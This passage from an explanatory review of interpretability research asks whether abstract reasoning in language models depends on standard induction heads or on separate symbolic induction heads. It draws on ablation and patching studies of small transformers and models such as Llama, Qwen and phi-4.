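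The test changes the representation only at the third item. A transformer that stores the rule elsewhere, or compares the items from the last position, could therefore have a low flip rate despite using an abstract rule. So a high flip rate is better evidence for an abstract representation than a low one is against it.

### Symbols without attention heads

The network without attention is a plain multilayer perceptron with four hidden blocks and about 17 million parameters. Its input is all the prompt's tokens joined into one long vector. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. It took about 40,000 steps to solve the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Li and Webb also changed the transformer's attention in ways that might have made symbolic computation harder, for example by using the same matrix for queries, keys and values. None of these changes prevented a high flip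 rate.

Since this network has no heads of any kind, applying an abstract rule to new tokens cannot require symbolic induction heads, symbol abstraction heads or standard induction heads. The term "symbolic induction head" describes one way to implement this computation.

But the result is too narrow to support a general claim about symbolic reasoning. Every prompt has five tokens in fixed places, so the network can learn separate weights for each place. A language model has to find the relevant items wherever they occur in a text, which attention is well suited to do. The intervention is also less precise without attention. The network keeps no separate vector for the third item, so Li and Webb had to change the network's whole hidden state. The flip rate shows that the network represents the rule independently of the tokens, but not where it does so or how it retrieves the right token.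 Li and Webb leave open how the network implements the mechanism.

They found a similar pattern in a second task, which requires binding names to properties, an ability that Yang and colleagues' three-stage account assumes. For example, the answer after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall", though the actual prompts used arbitrary tokens. Switching the label that ties the queried name to its property changed the answer in 100% of cases, both in a transformer and in a network without attention. The rate dropped to 44% when each token served only as a name or only as a property during training.

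These results do not show that Llama-3.1 70B could do without its symbolic induction heads. Li and Webb suspect that such heads develop only if training includes more varied rules or prompts that leave the rule uncertain. Each of their prompts contains a single example that fully determines the rule, so the model has no evidence to combine across examples. The heads in Llama may serve to combine such evidence. Training the same small transformer on prompts with several examples, some of them ambiguous, would test this.

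Literal induction could never have predicted the right token in the small transformers' training prompts, because no pair of tokens occurs twice in a prompt and the last token before the answer is always new. Symbol abstraction heads formed anyway, so the first stage of the symbolic circuit does not have to develop from heads that copy. It is less clear whether the second stage does. In Llama, symbolic induction heads are nearly the same as the FV heads for identity rules, and in Pythia many FV heads began as induction heads, but these findings come from different models and tasks. Scoring the heads of one model on all three tests throughout its training would show whether its symbolic induction heads also began as induction heads.

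## What losing induction heads would mean for reasoning

If symbolic induction heads are separate from standard ones, a model might lose the standard kind and still be able to reason. The argument runs as follows:

1. Abstract reasoning in language models runs on symbolic induction heads.
2. Symbolic induction heads are not standard induction heads.
3. Disabling the standard induction heads would therefore leave abstract reasoning intact.

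Both premises come from Yang and colleagues, who do not draw this conclusion. It does not follow from the premises alone, because symbolic induction heads could be distinct from standard induction heads and still need their output. A model may also use standard induction heads when it reasons, for work that symbolic ones don't do.

### How far the premises hold

The evidence that reasoning relies on symbolic induction heads is strongest for identity rules in large pretrained models. Yang and colleagues describe applying these rules as simple compared with the puzzles in debates about machine reasoning, though they consider it a paradigm case of abstraction over relations. They did not study proofs, planning or long calculations. Li and Webb's small networks applied identity rules without any symbolic induction heads, so the task doesn't require them.

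There is good evidence that the two kinds of head differ as groups, but a few heads could still belong to both. The evidence also covers only the middle stage of the circuit. In the last stage, retrieval heads fetch a literal token from the unfinished line, which is closer to ordinary copying. Under the ABB rule, that token follows an earlier caret, so a standard induction head at the final caret would attend to it too. Some retrieval heads might therefore also be standard induction heads. If so, disabling the standard heads would break the circuit at its last stage even if every symbolic induction head kept working.

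### Separate heads can depend on each other

Every head reads a residual stream that earlier heads have already written to. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) found a case where an induction head needs another head's output (*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*). They arranged a few random tokens in several orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", and joined these chunks in random order. In "b c a", "c" is followed by "a", but in "c b a" it is followed by "b". A head that attends equally to everything that has followed "c" can't single out the correct next token. In a harder version, the chunks also came in repeating orders.

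In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, some induction heads in later layers learned over the course of the prompt to attend to the successor from the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers did not. The same difference appeared in English text. When a text had mentioned both San Antonio and San Francisco and then returned to the Alamo, a late head at the next "San" favoured "Antonio", while an early head attended about equally to both cities.

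The late heads use information from what Saanum and colleagues call context matching heads. From the output of several such heads, a linear decoder identified with over 90% accuracy whether a chunk was the same as the one before it. When the researchers disabled one of these heads, which attends to the previous token, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. However, it almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the right chunk.

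In this example, the induction head depends on another head. The argument about reasoning would fail if symbolic induction heads depended on standard ones in the same way. In the three-stage account, symbolic induction heads depend on symbol abstraction heads, but Yang and colleagues did not trace that connection, so standard induction heads in earlier layers could supply part of the input. Researchers could check this by disabling the standard heads and testing whether the symbolic heads' outputs still distinguish ABA from ABB. If the outputs no longer do, restoring them from an intact run would show how much of the lost accuracy was due to this dependence.

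Induction scores alone would not reveal such a dependence. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) examined a small transformer with induction heads in its second layer. When the researchers disabled these heads one at a time, only one caused serious damage. That head had a low induction strength (the extra attention a head pays to the right token in the prompt), so an ablation that selected heads by induction strength would have missed it. Among the remaining heads, those with higher induction strength mattered more. The study suggests that the critical head routes essential information while the others match patterns.

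The answer also depends on what counts as losing induction heads. Wang's ablations in GPT-2 small showed that the heads that pass the behavioural test account for only part of the copying. Removing everything that supports induction would also remove previous-token heads, which have other uses. The context matching head that Saanum and colleagues disabled was a previous-token head.

### What different tasks demand

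Reasoning tasks differ in what they require from the prompt. The table shows the likely effect of disabling the standard induction heads in a large model while leaving its function vector (FV) heads intact.

| What the task demands | Example | Expected effect | Evidence from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | Repeat a list of random letters | Severe damage | Tested in several models, with clear damage |
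| Looking up a value given in the prompt | Find the price listed next to an item | Damage, especially when the question repeats the wording before the answer | Tested on artificial sequences |
| Applying a known relation to a new word | Give the opposite of "big" | Little damage | Tested, with little damage in most models |
| Applying a new rule to arbitrary tokens | Complete an ABA pattern | Little damage if the symbolic circuit is independent | Not tested in a large model |
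| Inference that reuses earlier lines | Follow a chain of "if A then B" rules | Damage that grows with the number of steps | Not tested directly in a large model |

For lookup, the best evidence comes from Saanum and colleagues, because their sequences require a model to choose between several tokens that have followed the current one. When they set the outputs of all induction heads to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. The researchers did not spare FV heads, but their sequences contain no question-and-answer pairs from which a model could infer a task. Lookup in ordinary language might depend less on induction, because the question often uses different words from the passage that contains the answer.

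The effect of losing induction heads can differ between known relations. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, disabling token induction heads spared translation, synonyms and antonyms in every model except Pythia, but capitalising a word in Llama-3 8B seems to use both token and concept induction heads. That makes sense because capitalising a word, unlike replacing it with a synonym, keeps its spelling.

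No published study appears to have disabled the standard induction heads of a large model and tested it on new identity rules. The closest experiments use classification tasks. Crosbie and Shutova found that Llama-3 8B could hardly recognise letter patterns without its top induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that disabling more than three induction heads in Llama-3.1 8B effectively removed its ability to detect the target patterns. However, disabling three improved performance on the letter tasks, an effect that faded as the researchers disabled more. In a task with two labels, a model that can no longer detect a pattern may favour one label, which raises its score on one class and lowers it on the other.

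These results do not settle what would happen with identity rules. In classification, the model outputs a label it has seen in the examples, but completing "ks ixe" with "ks" requires a token that appears in no earlier line. If the model stayed accurate after the ablation, that would be strong evidence for an independent symbolic route. If accuracy collapsed, the cause could be that one kind of head depends on the other, that the ablation also removed retrieval heads, or that some of the disabled heads belong to both kinds.

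### Deduction by repeated lookup

Induction heads can carry out some forms of inference themselves. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) trained a tiny transformer to decide whether a conclusion follows from five rules, such as whether A→E follows from K→F, C→D, B→C, A→B and D→E. Before answering, the model writes out the rules it needs in order: A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E. This is a simple form of chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps and then uses them as context.

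The model has two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs. It learned from 3,072 examples and solved new ones with almost perfect accuracy. Maltoni and Ferrara describe three operations:

- **Completing a rule.** Once the model has written "A→", the first layer copies A to the arrow. The second-layer head then finds the given rule "A→B" and writes B, as in the standard induction circuit.
- **Starting the next rule.** At the comma after "A→B", the same head looks for a given rule that begins with B and copies that B. It matches by content, as an induction head does, but copies the matching letter instead of the one after it.
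- **Deciding.** At the end, the second-layer head checks whether the last letter of the proposed conclusion appears at the end of any rule in the written chain.

Over 4,096 new problems, the second-layer head gave an average of 99.2% of its attention to the correct source when completing a rule and 99.8% when starting the next one. Maltoni and Ferrara inspected attention and decoded the queries, keys and values, but did not ablate the heads. Ablation would not have been very informative because the second layer has only one head, and disabling it would remove every operation that depends on it.

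This deduction is abstract in one sense, because the model applies the same procedure whatever the letters are. But it doesn't need a symbol that stands for different letters in different lines. A keeps the same name throughout the problem, so literal matching is enough to connect the rules. Many proofs and programs also refer to the same thing by the same name, and in those cases standard induction could handle much of the reasoning. In an ABA pattern, every line has new tokens, so no name carries over from one line to the next.

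Writing out the steps was essential to learning the procedure. When Maltoni and Ferrara trained a larger, six-layer model to give only the final yes or no, it memorised up to 150,000 training examples and did little better than guessing on new ones. In an early version of their data, prompts with a false conclusion unintentionally contained one more distinct letter than those with a true one. A small model trained on that version learned to count letters, and gave correct answers without written steps or any sign of induction heads. Removing induction heads from such a model would leave its score intact because it counts letters instead of reasoning.

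In a second task, a six-layer model found the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf with 99.9% accuracy. The prompt listed the links between nodes in random order. Because a node can have two branches, the model must trace the path back from the leaf before it can write the first step. Heads that resemble induction heads do this inside the network, following one link per layer. Earlier work suggests that when a path has more links than the model has layers, the model traces several sections in parallel, but how it joins them is still unclear.

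Longer inferences might also suffer more from a small loss of accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step requires one successful lookup, and that errors are independent. If disabling some heads lowers the success rate from 99% to 90%, a one-step task loses only nine percentage points. The chance of completing ten steps falls much further:

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90, \qquad 0.90^{10} \approx 0.35$$

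A model can sometimes notice and correct a mistake, so real errors may not accumulate this way. But a few-shot test with one-word answers could easily miss damage that would matter in a long derivation.

### Algebra with arbitrary symbols

Literal lookup helps with deduction from written rules, so such tasks can't show what a model does when lookup is impossible. For *In-Context Algebra* (2025), Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues trained small transformers on group theory problems that require more than lookup. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Each prompt consists of facts such as "kb = i", and the model has to complete the last one. The letters stand for different elements in each prompt, so the model must work out what they mean from the facts.

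With 200 facts in the prompt, about 90% of questions repeat an earlier fact, either exactly or with its two letters reversed. The model can answer most of these by copying the earlier answer. The main model has four layers of eight heads, and one head in the last layer does most of the copying. Patching this head's output from prompts with a repeated fact into prompts without one raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head also copies the answer to "ck" when the model is asked for "kc", even in groups where changing the order changes the answer.

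Todd and colleagues then tested the model on questions where neither the fact nor its reversed form appeared earlier. Accuracy was still close to perfect, so the model must have other methods, and they identified two.

One method uses the identity element, which leaves any element it combines with unchanged. If the prompt contains "dc = c", then *d* is the identity and "dp" must be *p*. One head raises the scores of both letters in the question, *d* and *p*. When the copying head has nothing to copy, it attends to earlier facts involving the identity and lowers the score of that element, here *d*, which leaves *p* as the answer.

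The other method is elimination. Suppose a group has three elements, *k*, *m* and *r*, and the prompt contains "km = k" and "kk = r". In a group, combining *k* with different elements always gives different results, so "kr" can't be *k* or *r* and must be *m*. The model tracks which letters belong to the same group and lowers the scores of those that earlier facts rule out. Todd and colleagues found directions in the last layer's attention output that carry each kind of information. When they patched one set of directions between prompts, the answer changed as predicted. Several heads contribute to these directions.

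To estimate how much these methods could explain, the researchers wrote a program for each and applied them in turn to the questions that copying cannot answer. The identity method solved 28.7% and elimination another 39.1%. Combining facts in a chain, as in ordinary algebra, could have solved a further 16.9%, but the model was much less reliable on problems that required this, getting 60.2% of them right with 50 facts in the prompt.

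This experiment counts against both premises of the argument. First, in some cases the model reasons over arbitrary symbols by promoting some letters and suppressing others, which does not look like the three-stage circuit. Todd and colleagues did not test for symbolic induction heads, however, so these may also have been present. Second, the head that copies facts also helps with identity problems. Copying heads and reasoning heads are therefore not strictly separate in this model, and disabling the copying head would probably harm some answers that copying could not produce.

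Elimination depends less on that head, so it might partly survive. During training, the model learned to copy before it improved on identity and elimination problems. The researchers suggest that these abilities build on copying. The order alone doesn't establish this, and HAPAX shows that other abilities that usually appear after copying can develop even when the model copies much less.

### Reasoning written out by larger models

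Larger models also write out their reasoning, but the available ablations concern other groups of heads. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identified "logical reasoning heads" and disabled them while models wrote deductions. On artificial problems, this reduced the share of correct steps more than disabling random heads did, in some cases even when three times as many random heads were disabled.

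In the same study, the damaged version of Microsoft's phi-4 still got 44.6% and 29.2% of the final answers right on two tests of deduction, but mostly by guessing after a series of steps that looked like an argument but were incorrect. Scoring only the final answers can therefore make reasoning look better preserved than it is. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, disabling any one type of these heads did about as much damage as disabling random heads.

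*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) examined how Qwen and Gemma models count items in a long text. When the models wrote out their reasoning, disabling enough of the heads selected for targeted retrieval hurt their ability to name the next item more than disabling random heads in the same layers did. When they answered without written reasoning, disabling a different, broader set of heads had a less consistent effect. However, the intact models were right only 13% to 29% of the time in that condition, so they had little accuracy to lose.

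Both results suggest that written reasoning depends on finding the right item in earlier text. Induction heads can do this, but so can heads that search by meaning or position. Measuring the induction scores of the heads in these two studies would show how many are standard induction heads. Disabling the standard heads and checking each written step would directly test the prediction for long inferences.

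### Whether the mechanism is symbolic

The argument for intact reasoning also assumes that symbolic induction heads process symbols. Yang and colleagues say that they do, because the variables stay the same when the tokens change and act as pointers. They regard this as evidence that language models are not "stochastic parrots" that merely reproduce statistical patterns. They also think it shows that networks can learn to process symbols without built-in machinery for it.

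Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, draw more cautious conclusions from successful reasoning. They point out that modern networks combine familiar elements in new ways, produce new structures and learn from few examples. For instance, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a syntactic structure not found in its training data. People once took such abilities as evidence that the human mind is a symbolic system. If networks have them too, the abilities are no longer evidence of which kind of system produced them.

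They propose separating two levels of description. A symbolic system such as logic or grammar defines the problem and its correct answers, while a neural network may describe the process that finds those answers, often approximately. On this view, "ABA" can correctly describe a task without being a symbol inside the model that solves it.

The two positions are compatible, and Taylor Webb is an author of both papers. Griffiths and colleagues call for studies of how networks represent symbolic computations, and Yang and colleagues' patching experiments are an example. Griffiths and colleagues expect most networks to fall between implementing a traditional symbolic system and having nothing like one. Yang and colleagues' results fit this, since the heads' outputs also retain some information about particular tokens. People may not be fully symbolic either, since both humans and language models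 judge an argument's validity partly by whether its content is believable.

Researchers also dispute how reliable these abilities are. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell questioned whether language models' analogical reasoning is robust, and Yang and colleagues cite such doubts as a reason to study the mechanisms behind it. But a mechanism may work on some problems and not on others. Griffiths and colleagues note that changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Some of Li and Webb's small models also failed when the token statistics changed.

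A large model may use its symbolic circuit on familiar layouts and rely more on similar examples in the prompt when the layout is unfamiliar. Standard induction heads could then matter little for ordinary analogies but much more for altered ones. Disabling the same induction heads on the ordinary and altered versions of a problem would test this.
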